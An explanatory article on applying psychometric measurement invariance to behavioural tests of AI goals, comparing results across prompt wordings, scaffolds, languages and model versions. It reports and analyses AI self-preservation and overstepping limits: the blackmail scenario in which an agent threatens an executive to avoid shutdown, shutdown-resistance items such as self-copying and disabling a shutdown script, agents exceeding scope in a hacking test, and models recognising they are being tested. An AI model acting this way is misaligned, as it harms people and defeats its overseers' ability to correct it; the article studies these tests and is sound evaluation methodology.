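# Measurement invariance in tests of AI goals: comparing results across wordings, scaffolds, languages and model versions

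## Tests of an AI system's goals and the comparisons made with them

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the underlying trait get the same distribution of scores whatever the circumstances in which they take it. The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and abilities, where researchers use it to judge, for example, whether scores on a questionnaire and on its translation mean the same thing. Researchers who test what AI systems are inclined to do now face a similar problem when they compare results across prompt wordings or model versions.

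Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs trained on text. Developers increasingly connect them to email, files and other software so that they can carry out tasks as agents. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a model will try to achieve by inspecting its internals, so they put it in a contrived situation and watch what it does. A goal-relevant test is a behavioural test whose result researchers use as evidence of what the system is disposed to pursue or avoid. The property the test is meant to measure, such as a disposition to resist shutdown, is called its construct.

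Most tests of AI systems measure capability, whereas goal-relevant tests measure propensity, which is how readily a system takes a kind of action when it is able to. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe the difference as what a subject can do versus what it tends to do. More capability does not lower the chance of success at a task, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that both too much and too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a reckless investor and one too cautious to act both lose money. Capability testers try to get the best performance the system can give, while propensity testers usually have to avoid coaching the model because that would alter the tendency they are studying.

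The same test can measure both capability and goals, depending on how people use its result. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the capabilities of the model Claude Mythos 5 with a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines those runs for evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what its developers intend.

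### How runs become a rate

An item is one scored question, scenario or decision point in a test. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 35 items, one for each pairing of five kinds of threat with seven industries. In each, an agent doing routine office work comes across a threat to itself or its aims and an opportunity for misconduct. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can behave well on one run of an item and badly on the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each item 25 times, for a total of 875 runs per model.

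A scorer then turns each transcript into a result. The scorer may be a fixed rule or a person, but here, as in most recent work, it was another language model, which graded each transcript using a rubric written for that scenario. GPT-5.4 had a misalignment rate of 12.5%, or about 109 of the 875 runs.

The judging model's mistakes affect such a figure. When a human expert labelled 105 of the responses without seeing the model's verdicts, the two agreed well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The model often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, so its mistakes tended to go in one direction. Narrower instructions can help. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave their judging models a description of one concrete act for each test environment, such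 as suppressing a particular message, and revised the wording until misclassifications were rare.

Chance is a separate source of error. If a model blackmails someone in 8 of 20 runs, its reported rate is 40%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty of a proportion, runs from 22% to 61%. With 80 blackmails in 200 runs, it would run from about 33% to 47%. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used the same formula with 20 runs per model. They warn that this is enough to establish that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models by rate. Their intervals cover only chance variation between runs and don't include errors by the judging model.

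An average over items also depends on which items the designers chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.1% in AM-Bench, but its rate reached 84.6% under the kind of threat that affected it most, so a benchmark with more scenarios of that kind would have given the same model a higher average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize single summary rates in general for this reason, and add that such rates mix propensity with capability whenever the situations differ in difficulty.

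### The blackmail scenario

The best-known test relevant to AI goals comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025 with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the test, an AI agent called Alex has access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Its system prompt, or standing instructions, gives it the goal of advancing American interests, but the company is moving towards a global strategy. Alex learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut Alex down and replace it at five o'clock that afternoon. Alex can also write emails, and a run counts as blackmail if Alex uses the affair as a threat to stop the shutdown.

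The scenario contains two pressures, a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement, and experimenters can remove either. The online post *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports results for smaller models, with 100 runs per condition. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs with both pressures, in 1% with only the threat, and in none with only the goal conflict.

Among the large models of 2025, the rates were far higher, reaching 96% for Claude Opus 4, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Developers have long since replaced these models, and the rates matter here mainly as the starting point for later comparisons.

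Low blackmail rates in this scenario need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Three of the seven smaller models never blackmailed. A keyword search of the models' written reasoning found that one of the three, Phi-4, mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 23% of its runs. Another, Llama 3 8B, mentioned it in only 14% and produced incoherent text when the prompt was longer, and the post attributes its zero score to lack of ability. Ministral 8B, which is about the same size, mentioned leverage in 99 of 100 runs and blackmailed in 18. Of the two zero scores, only Phi-4's looks like evidence about propensity.

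### Four comparisons

Nobody expects a real office to resemble Summit Bridge closely, so a blackmail rate on its own predicts little. It is mainly useful for comparison with the rate obtained after a change in the wording of the test, the scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and steps), the language, or the model version.

Wording is the easiest to change. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran a simplified blackmail scenario 200 times per condition. One condition added neutral facts about the company to the system prompt, and another added a passage of similar length telling the model that its colleagues valued and trusted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded coercively in 41.5% of runs with the neutral facts and 19.0% with the trusting passage. Hryszko concludes that a model's apparent relationship with its users governs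 how it reacts to threats. But the trusting passage also told the model that it was not being tested, so the two prompts differed in more than warmth. Wording changes can also raise rates, as when Ministral 8B went from 18% to 68% after the experimenters added three permissive lines.

A typical claim about scaffolds is that software which makes a model reason in a set way before acting will make it behave better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recorded that prediction in advance, then tested such a scaffold on the blackmail scenario. The scores changed, but from outright refusals to hedged or unfinished answers. The most likely reason is that the scaffold made the models write longer responses, and the length limit cut them off partway through refusing.

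Studies differ on whether language affects how agents behave. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of interacting agents in 16 languages. Raising the share of agents with safety instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese, and the 16 languages split evenly between these two patterns. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured how far agents assist with illicit tasks over several turns of conversation and found no strong effect of language. The paper considers whether models might be more willing to help in less widely used languages but also less capable, so that the two effects cancel. However, three models tested on harmless tasks showed similar ability in every language, which counts against that explanation. The two studies measured different constructs, so their results need not conflict. Both assume that translated scenarios,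 and the scorer reading the replies, work as they do in English.

Comparisons between model versions have the most public influence, because developers use them to report progress. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of up to 96%, while every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, and it attributes the improvement to changes in safety training. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from AM-Bench, where the rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

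### The disposition behind the scores

All these claims go beyond the scores to something that nobody observes directly. Psychometricians call it a latent variable, written θ, which is assumed to affect the answers to several items at once. Arithmetical skill, for example, would explain why a pupil who gets one sum right tends to get others right too. Järviniemi and colleagues find it useful to think of a language model as having many latent properties, including propensities for self-preservation and for interfering with processes that humans have set up.

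In an example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system with a slight preference for red objects must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, the preference is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the same system chooses correctly. The score differs because the item changed, even though θ is the same in both cases.

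The reverse difficulty arises when one score fits several latent variables. Järviniemi and colleagues imagine a newly trained model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. It may care less about its continued existence, or it may have become more reluctant to disturb any procedure set up by humans. The shutdown test cannot distinguish between these explanations, which predict different behaviour under a threat that does not look like a shutdown. The study therefore focuses on how behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes, such as whether interfering would work.

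### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for measuring change. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 96% means odds of 24. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about 3.18 at 96% and about −3.18 at 4%. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate.

| Change in rate | Percentage points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
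|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 24 | 49 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 5.2 | 1.65 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.2 | 0.16 |

The first three changes each roughly double the odds, though they range from 1 to 17 percentage points. The last two are the same size in percentage points but change the odds by very different amounts. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the odds scale because a move from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Percentage points may still be better for estimating harm, since a rise from 33% to 50% means 17 more bad outcomes in every hundred runs, while a rise from 1% to 2% means one more. Log-odds suit the study of dispositions because the usual statistical models assume that a given shift in θ changes an item's log-odds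 by a fixed amount, whatever the starting rate.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. In AM-Bench, the drop between the two GPT versions (8.3 points) is larger than the drop between the two Claude versions (6.8 points). In odds, however, the GPT drop is a factor of about 3 and the Claude drop is a factor of more than 30. The Claude factor is sensitive to single runs, since 0.2% of 875 runs is two runs. One more would put it at roughly 22, and one fewer at roughly 65. A rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds. If a model never blackmails in 100 runs, its true rate could still be nearly 3%.

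Using log-odds also helps avoid reading too much into a missing effect. Hryszko's trusting passage cut the odds of coercion in Gemini 2.5 Pro by a factor of 3. Claude Opus 4 went from 4 coercive runs in 200 (2.0%) to three, while an equally strong effect would have left it with one or two. These counts are too small to show whether the passage affected Opus 4 as much as Gemini or not at all.

That starting rate of 2.0% is puzzling because Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs in the original scenario. At that highest rate, the odds of blackmail were nearly 1,200 times those in the rerun. Hryszko suggests that developers may have added safeguards after the first results came out, which would have changed the system. But the rerun also changed the test by replacing a task of many steps with a single reply and altering the tools and information available.

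The perfect scores of later Claude models raise the same doubt. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of its blackmail tests because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative (in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison). A fall from 96% to zero may mean that the disposition has changed or that the test no longer measures it as it once did, and it is impossible to tell which from the two rates alone.

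## What it means for a test to measure the same thing in two conditions

Gideon Mellenbergh gave psychometrics its formal definition of an invariant test in 1989, and later authors often cite it from Meredith's *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). A test is measurement invariant if

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for all values of X, θ and g. X is the score, either on one item or on several together. θ is the latent variable, such as a disposition to resist shutdown, and g is the condition, such as a particular wording or model version. F stands for a probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is therefore the distribution of scores among respondents who have a particular θ and take the test in condition g. The right side is the distribution among all respondents with that θ, whatever their condition.

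For an item with two outcomes, the distribution is a single probability. Suppose models with a certain reluctance to be shut down blackmail in 30% of runs under one wording. Invariance requires that equally reluctant models also blackmail in 30% of runs under the other wording, and that the rates match at every other level of reluctance. The overall rates can still differ between the two wordings, since the models tested under them may differ in θ.

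Meredith proved that the equation holds exactly when the score and the condition are statistically independent at each level of θ. Once θ is known, knowing the condition doesn't help predict the score. In causal terms, a condition can affect scores on an invariant test only through the latent variable (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014, *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*).

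The definition covers the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. Meredith also defined a weaker version that requires only the same average and the same spread at each level of θ. He kept the spread because, when a test selects people for jobs, equally qualified applicants have different chances of passing if scores are more scattered in one group. A developer that releases a model only when its misconduct score stays below a limit would have the same problem if one condition gave noisier scores than another.

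Invariance also holds only for the conditions compared. In Meredith's example, a test works the same way for men and women, but not once researchers divide each sex into age groups. Similarly, a scenario that works the same way in English and Japanese overall may work differently in the two languages under a particular scaffold.

### Impact and measurement difference

Two sets of scores can differ because the respondents differ in θ, which psychometricians call impact, or because the test works differently for them. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) illustrates this with an intelligence test. If men did better on an item because their average intelligence was higher, that would be impact. If men did better than women of equal intelligence, the item would be biased or, more neutrally, would show differential item functioning (DIF). The later Claude models'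 perfect blackmail scores would reflect impact if they came from a weaker disposition to blackmail, and a measurement difference if they came from recognizing the scenario.

An item can fail the definition and still be a good measure of something else. Borsboom and his co-authors imagine a psychologist who has no tape measure and must estimate people's height with a questionnaire. One item reads "I would do well on a basketball team." A fairly tall woman compares herself with other women and agrees, while a man of the same height compares himself with other men and disagrees. The item is biased as a measure of height, but it works equally well for both sexes as a measure of height relative to one's own sex. A system prompt that casts a model as a security tester might similarly change the standard for acceptable conduct without changing the model's readiness to break rules.

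### Why one score cannot separate them

The simplest measurement model makes the expected score a straight-line function of the latent variable:

X = τ + λθ

The intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero, and the loading λ is how much the score rises when θ rises by one unit. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 under one wording of a test and 50 under another. The table gives invented values for the first wording and three possible explanations for the higher score under the second.

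| | τ | λ | θ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 10 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Second wording: stronger disposition | 10 | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Second wording: higher intercept | 30 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| Second wording: higher loading | 10 | 40 | 1 | 50 |

In a blackmail test, the intercept would rise if the judging model began to mistake more harmless phrases for threats, whatever the tested model was inclined to do. The loading would rise if the new wording made the opportunity for blackmail more obvious, so that the same inclination led to blackmail more often. The disposition could have weakened while the score went up, since a θ of 0.5 with an intercept of 40 and a loading of 20 also gives 50. The score provides one equation for three unknowns, so running the test more times makes the 50 more precise but doesn't separate them.

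Adding items helps up to a point. For example, three items might have loadings of 10, 20 and 30. If θ rises by one unit and nothing else changes, their scores rise by 10, 20 and 30 points. If the scores instead rise by 10, 20 and 0, at least one item must be working differently. But rises of exactly 10, 20 and 30 would also occur if θ stayed the same and each intercept shifted by that amount. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to assume that some items, called anchor items, work alike in both conditions. *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* concludes more generally that studies relying only on observed scores generally cannot establish either that a test is biased or that it is not.

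For yes-or-no behaviour, the log-odds of the behaviour replace X. In Hryszko's experiment, the trusting passage lowered the log-odds of coercion in Gemini 2.5 Pro from −0.34 to −1.45. If the loading is 1, a fall of 1.11 in either θ or the intercept could explain the change. A fall in θ would fit Hryszko's interpretation, but the passage's assurance that this was not a test might have lowered the intercept instead.

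### Stability, reliability and validity

Scores on an invariant test should change when θ changes. A test that gave the same result before and after successful safety training would be a poor one, even though people often take stable scores as a sign that a test is working. Total scores can also stay the same when individual items have changed in opposite directions.

Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, discusses a real case of this involving the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. Five research teams used different methods to look for bias in the same set of answers from English and Spanish speakers, and all five found it in four of the 21 items. Naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers, while repeating a phrase ("no ifs, ands, or buts" in the English version) was easier for Spanish speakers. Across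 the whole test these biases cancelled almost exactly, so the total scores were fit for comparing the two groups. Removing the four items could have made that comparison worse.

The same could happen in a test of AI agents. Suppose a new wording raises the rate of misconduct from 30% to 50% in one scenario and lowers it from 30% to 10% in another, while θ stays the same. The average is still 30%, so someone who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the wording makes no difference.

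Reliability is the consistency of scores when a test is repeated. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats stability across paraphrases and tool configurations as reliability, and consistency across languages and deployment settings as invariance. Meredith's definition of invariance applies to any type of condition, so it covers paraphrases too. If θ is the same but one paraphrase always gives 20% and another always gives 60%, the test is highly reliable within each wording but not invariant between them.

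This difference affects how researchers should summarise sensitivity to prompts. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models questionnaires under two prompts and matched the answers by model, language and repeat. It reported both the average size of the differences and the average with plus and minus signs kept. If half of the scores rise by 10 points and half fall by 10, the average size is 10 but the signed average is zero. Random scatter alone can produce a large average size, whereas a signed average well away from zero suggests a systematic shift. But a signed average across the nine models will miss a shift that raises scores in some models and lowers them in others.

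A test is valid if it measures the intended construct. *Machine Psychometrics* gives the example of a test meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, that actually measures politeness. That test would not be valid, but it could be perfectly invariant if it measured politeness equally well in every condition.

### Reliable scores that did not match behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested these properties separately in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 language models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behavior in ordinary tasks.

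Reliability was moderate. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as consistently as a comparison group of 144 people. This was a low standard, since Llama 3.3 70B fell within the human range on the sexism questionnaire while repeating its exact answer to only 41% of the items. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

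The scores were also related to each other as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. These results alone would have given a researcher some grounds for trusting the questionnaires.

The comparison with behaviour left out one model, which could not follow the task instructions well enough, and covered the other 16. To measure sexism, Jung and colleagues had each model write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and counted words associated with gender stereotypes. To measure racism, they asked for housing recommendations for white and Black users and compared how well-off the suggested neighbourhoods were. For both sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, so models that scored lower for prejudice tended to show more of it in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had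 a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16.

Jung and colleagues did not test for invariance, and their results have more than one possible explanation. The questionnaires may measure something other than sexism and racism in every model, such as a readiness to reject offensive statements. That would also explain why the sexism and racism scores rise and fall together. In that case the questionnaires might be invariant but would not be valid.

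Alternatively, the intercept may differ between models. Suppose one model has a θ of 1 and an intercept of 2, while another has a θ of 2 but an intercept of 0 because its safety training makes it disown prejudiced statements. With a loading of 1, the first scores 3 and the second scores 2, so the model with the lower θ gets the higher score. Jung and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which blunt questions about sensitive subjects set off safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises related evidence from Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers move towards the socially desirable end of a scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and that the shift grows with capability. However, that shift built up as a model answered more items, so it may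 not apply to Jung and colleagues' results, since they presented each item separately.

The behavioural tasks may also measure more than prejudice. The gap in housing recommendations widened steadily with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Steering people towards prosperous neighbourhoods requires knowledge of which ones are prosperous, so part of that increase may reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. The negative correlations are strong evidence against using the questionnaires to predict behaviour, but weaker evidence about which models are most prejudiced.

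### Bringing the definition to language models

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had already applied Meredith's definition to AI. The researchers pointed out that the definition covers a population whose members all have the latent trait. Anyone who gives a language model a human personality test and reads the score in the usual way is therefore assuming that the model has personality in the human sense.

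They first compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality questionnaire online. Such questionnaires include opposite statements, for example that one is extraverted and that one is introverted. People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, but the models tended to agree with both. On a measure of this tendency, people averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored about 1.5. GPT-4's result was not statistically significant, because about one person in nine scored at least as high.

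Sühr and colleagues then used factor analysis, which estimates from the pattern of answers how strongly each item depends on each latent variable. Factor analysis requires respondents who differ, so they gave each AI model 100 short descriptions of fictional people to imitate. In human data, the items of this second questionnaire fall into five groups that match five personality traits, but none of the AI models reproduced those groups. They concluded that the test was not invariant between humans and the AI models. They could not run the usual formal comparison, which fits one measurement model to both groups at once, because no version of the measurement model adequately fitted the AI answers alone.

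The simplest version of the model did not fit the human answers well either, so poor fit needs careful interpretation. On an index where 0.95 is acceptable, the fit was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for humans. The two differed in more realistic versions of the model. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the fit rose to 0.90 for humans and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. When the model also allowed for a general tendency to agree, the fit for human answers became roughly acceptable, but the calculation for the AI answers failed to reach a solution.

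The study also shows that a high reliability figure can be misleading. Llama 2 scored 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent the answers to a set of items are, compared with 0.87 for humans, but its answers fitted the simplest model worst of all, at 0.49. Alpha indicates reliability only if the items share one underlying variable, and here the evidence suggested they did not.

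### What counts as the respondent

Sühr and colleagues needed 100 fictional people because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost the same answers every time without them. This raises the question of who or what is taking the test, which hardly comes up with human beings. An AI respondent could be a set of weights (the numbers, learned in training, that define a model), the weights together with a prompt, or one member of a family of models. Philosophers disagree on the related question of what makes up an AI system's identity. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around the single running instance, the model or the persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

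The choice of respondent determines what counts as a condition. If the respondent is the set of weights, a system prompt is part of the circumstances, and researchers can ask whether a test is invariant between two prompts. They can also give the same respondent both versions with no memory of the first, which is impossible with people. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the human participants answered the original and reworded items in one session, and the researchers acknowledge that memory may have affected the results. Because the same weights take both versions, a difference in results can't be due to different respondents, which is a common explanation for differences between human groups. However, θ may still differ between the two runs, since a prompt may change what the model is trying to do.

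If the respondent is the weights plus the prompt, a new system prompt creates a new respondent. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) used a design that suits this view, giving 13 small models five personas and varying the rest of the prompt in ways that should not matter. A personality test is supposed to detect differences between personas, while differences due to the rest of the prompt are measurement error. In most models, changing the task instruction or the answer-option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, the supposedly irrelevant changes accounted for more of the variation in answers than the personas did.

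Researchers can correlate scores across models if they treat the models as members of a family or wider population, but the sample is then a problem. Jung and colleagues correlated scores across 17 models, including four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 2.5, which are hardly independent individuals. Jung and colleagues still regarded each model as an individual and declined to use factor analysis, because nobody has established which differences between language models should count as individual differences.

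Which populations to compare depends on the decision the test results will inform. A company that deploys an assistant with a fixed system prompt mainly needs to know how the assistant behaves with that prompt. A developer that releases weights for others to build on needs to know how the model behaves under many prompts. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations, but that requirement is indefinite until someone specifies the populations.

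### Does a framing change the measurement or the goal?

Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to increase a shop's sales, and a second version adds that it must do so "at all costs". With the same weights, the agent deceives customers in 10% of runs under the first prompt and 40% under the second, so the odds of deception are six times as high.

The phrase may have changed the goal. Sales now matter more to the agent relative to everything else, so θ has risen and the test has correctly detected the increase. This is impact, even though a prompt produced it. Alternatively, the agent may pursue sales exactly as strongly as before but take the phrase as permission to deceive. The deception rate then rises at the same level of θ, which is a measurement difference. Adolf and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in people. A questionnaire meant to track daily changes in someone's agreeableness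 may also be sensitive to mood, in which case changes in score mix the two.

Testers could help separate the readings by giving the agent tasks in which it can raise sales without deceiving anyone, but doing so takes extra time or interferes with another assignment. A stronger goal should make the agent sacrifice more in these tasks too, while permission to deceive should not change what it does in them.

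Researchers could also add an explicit ban on deception to both prompts. If "at all costs" works only as permission, the agent should then deceive at similar rates with and without the phrase. If it still deceives more often with the phrase, that suggests the phrase changes its goal. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the agent might take the phrase as overriding the ban.

A rise in θ should move each item's log-odds in proportion to its loading, so an item with twice the loading should move twice as far. If the effect appears only in scenarios where an employer could plausibly authorise the misconduct, permission is a better explanation than a rise in θ. Even a perfectly proportional pattern would leave the ambiguity described earlier, because every intercept could have shifted by exactly the amount that a change in θ would produce. Testers should also remove "at all costs" from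 the transcripts before scoring them, because a judging model might treat the same sales pitch more severely after reading it.

Part of the disagreement is about what θ means rather than about the evidence. If θ is the strength of the goal the agent is pursuing in this conversation, a sentence in the prompt can change it. If θ is a lasting property of the weights, the sentence cannot change it, and the gap between 10% and 40% must come from somewhere else. Adolf and colleagues mention a way to connect temporary states and lasting traits in human psychology. A person's state varies from one situation to the next, but its average and spread over a representative set of situations may be stable enough to count as personality characteristics. By analogy, the disposition of a set of weights would be its pattern of behaviour over a representative set of prompts, and a strong reaction to "at all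 costs" would be part of that pattern. The measured disposition would then depend on how often testers decided such a phrase should appear in the set.

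## Three degrees of sameness: configural, metric and scalar invariance

Psychometricians usually distinguish three levels of invariance. A test has configural invariance if the same items group together in every condition, metric invariance if the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance if the intercepts are also equal. Each level permits comparisons that the one below it does not. To find out which level a test reaches, researchers fit one statistical model to the answers from all the conditions, then require more of its parameters to be equal across conditions at each step.

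### The factor model for several groups

In *Simultaneous Factor Analysis in Several Populations*, Jöreskog (1970) showed how to fit a factor model to several groups at once while holding any chosen part of the model equal across them. If the model fits almost as well with a part held equal as with that part free, the groups plausibly share it. Jöreskog's version covered the loadings and the spread of scores but not the averages, which Sörbom added in 1974. Meredith later stressed that testing the higher levels of invariance requires modelling the averages.

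The model extends the straight-line equation for a single score to many respondents, items and conditions:

X_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg θ_i + ε_ijg

X_ijg is the score of respondent i on item j in condition g, and ε is random error that averages zero. Each item may have a different intercept and loading in each condition. If θ has average α_g and variance ψ_g among the respondents in condition g, the model predicts that

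average score on item j = τ_jg + λ_jg α_g

covariance of items j and k = λ_jg λ_kg ψ_g

The covariance of two items measures how much their scores rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on the intercepts, so covariances give evidence only about the loadings. Once the loadings are known, the items' average scores give evidence about the intercepts.

Suppose a test of resistance to shutdown has three scenarios, in which the agent can threaten an executive, copy itself to another server or disable a shutdown script. A judging model scores how far the agent goes in each. The intercepts are 2, 1 and 3, and the loadings are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. An agent with a θ of 2 has expected scores of 4.0, 2.6 and 4.0, which add up to 10.6. The intercepts sum to 6 and the loadings to 2.3, so an evaluator can recover θ by subtracting 6 from the total and dividing by 2.3.

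A new framing might change the test by leading the judging model to read firm emails as threats, which would raise the first intercept by 1.5. Or it might hide the shutdown script from the agent. The score on that scenario would then stay at 3 however strongly the agent resists shutdown, so the item's loading would be zero. The last column of the table gives the θ an evaluator would infer by applying the original formula in every case.

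| | True θ | Threat | Copying | Script | Total | Inferred θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original framing | 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 2.00 |
| Original framing | 4 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.00 |
| Threat intercept 1.5 higher | 2 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 2.65 |
| Threat intercept 1.5 higher | 4 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 4.65 |
| Script loading zero | 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 1.57 |
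| Script loading zero | 4 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 3.13 |

### Configural invariance

Configural invariance requires the same items to depend on the same latent variable in every condition, but the loadings and intercepts can differ. Suppose a test has six shutdown scenarios, three played out by email and three on a command line. With one scaffold, models that resist shutdown in any scenario tend to resist in all six. Another scaffold makes the command line so awkward that resisting there depends mostly on technical skill. The six items then split into two groups, and the test no longer has a single θ to compare with the one from the first scaffold.

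Researchers check this level by fitting the model separately in each condition and seeing whether it describes the answers adequately. This check needs at least four items. Three items have three variances and three covariances, and a model with three loadings and three error variances can always reproduce those six numbers exactly, so the three-scenario test above would pass however poor it was.

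Configural invariance only establishes that it makes sense to ask about loadings and intercepts. It does not by itself permit any comparison of scores, according to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023).

### Metric invariance

Metric invariance requires each item to have the same loading in every condition. In the example, if θ has a variance of 1, the covariances are 0.80 between threat and copying, 0.50 between threat and script, and 0.40 between copying and script. If θ had a variance of 2 among the models tested under another framing, all three covariances would double. If instead the script loading fell to zero, the two covariances involving the script would fall to zero and the other would stay at 0.80. A change in the variance of θ could not produce that pattern, so researchers can detect the unequal loading from the data.

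The standard test uses the chi-square statistic, which measures the distance between the model's predictions and the data. Researchers fit the model once with the loadings free and once with the loadings equal. The restricted model is nested in the free one, meaning that it is the same model with fewer adjustable parameters, so it can never fit better. For three items in two conditions, equal loadings remove two adjustable parameters. If the loadings are equal, chi-square will rise by more than 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a larger rise is evidence that they differ.

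Equal loadings let researchers compare differences and associations. Suppose safety training lowers θ from 4 to 2. If only the threat intercept differs between the framings, the total falls by 4.6 points under both, and an evaluator correctly infers a fall of 2. If the script loading is zero under the new framing, the total falls by only 3.6 points there. The evaluator infers a fall of about 1.57 and may conclude that the training works less well under that framing, even though its effect on θ was the same.

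The same applies to the relation between θ and another variable. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how much attitudes change with each year of age in the two countries, but they cannot tell which country has the more favourable attitudes. The age comparison has to use covariances or regression slopes, because correlations also depend on how much people in each country vary, which metric invariance does not make equal.

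### Scalar invariance

To compare levels of θ, researchers need equal intercepts as well. Average item scores then differ between framings in proportion to the loadings, which are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 in the example. The new framing instead adds 1.5, 0 and 0 points. An evaluator who looks only at the total infers a θ of 2.65 when the true value is still 2.

Meredith found a failure of this kind in data on 86 women and 71 men who took 12 cognitive tests at about age 53. He modelled the scores with three common abilities and allowed the averages on some tests to differ between the sexes for reasons specific to those tests. When he required the common abilities to explain every sex difference in the averages, chi-square rose from 143.27 to 191.05. The requirement removed eight adjustable parameters, so a rise of 15.5 would have been significant at the 5% level. One of the tests that worked differently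 for men and women covered general information, and Meredith thought this was almost surely because the men in the sample had more education.

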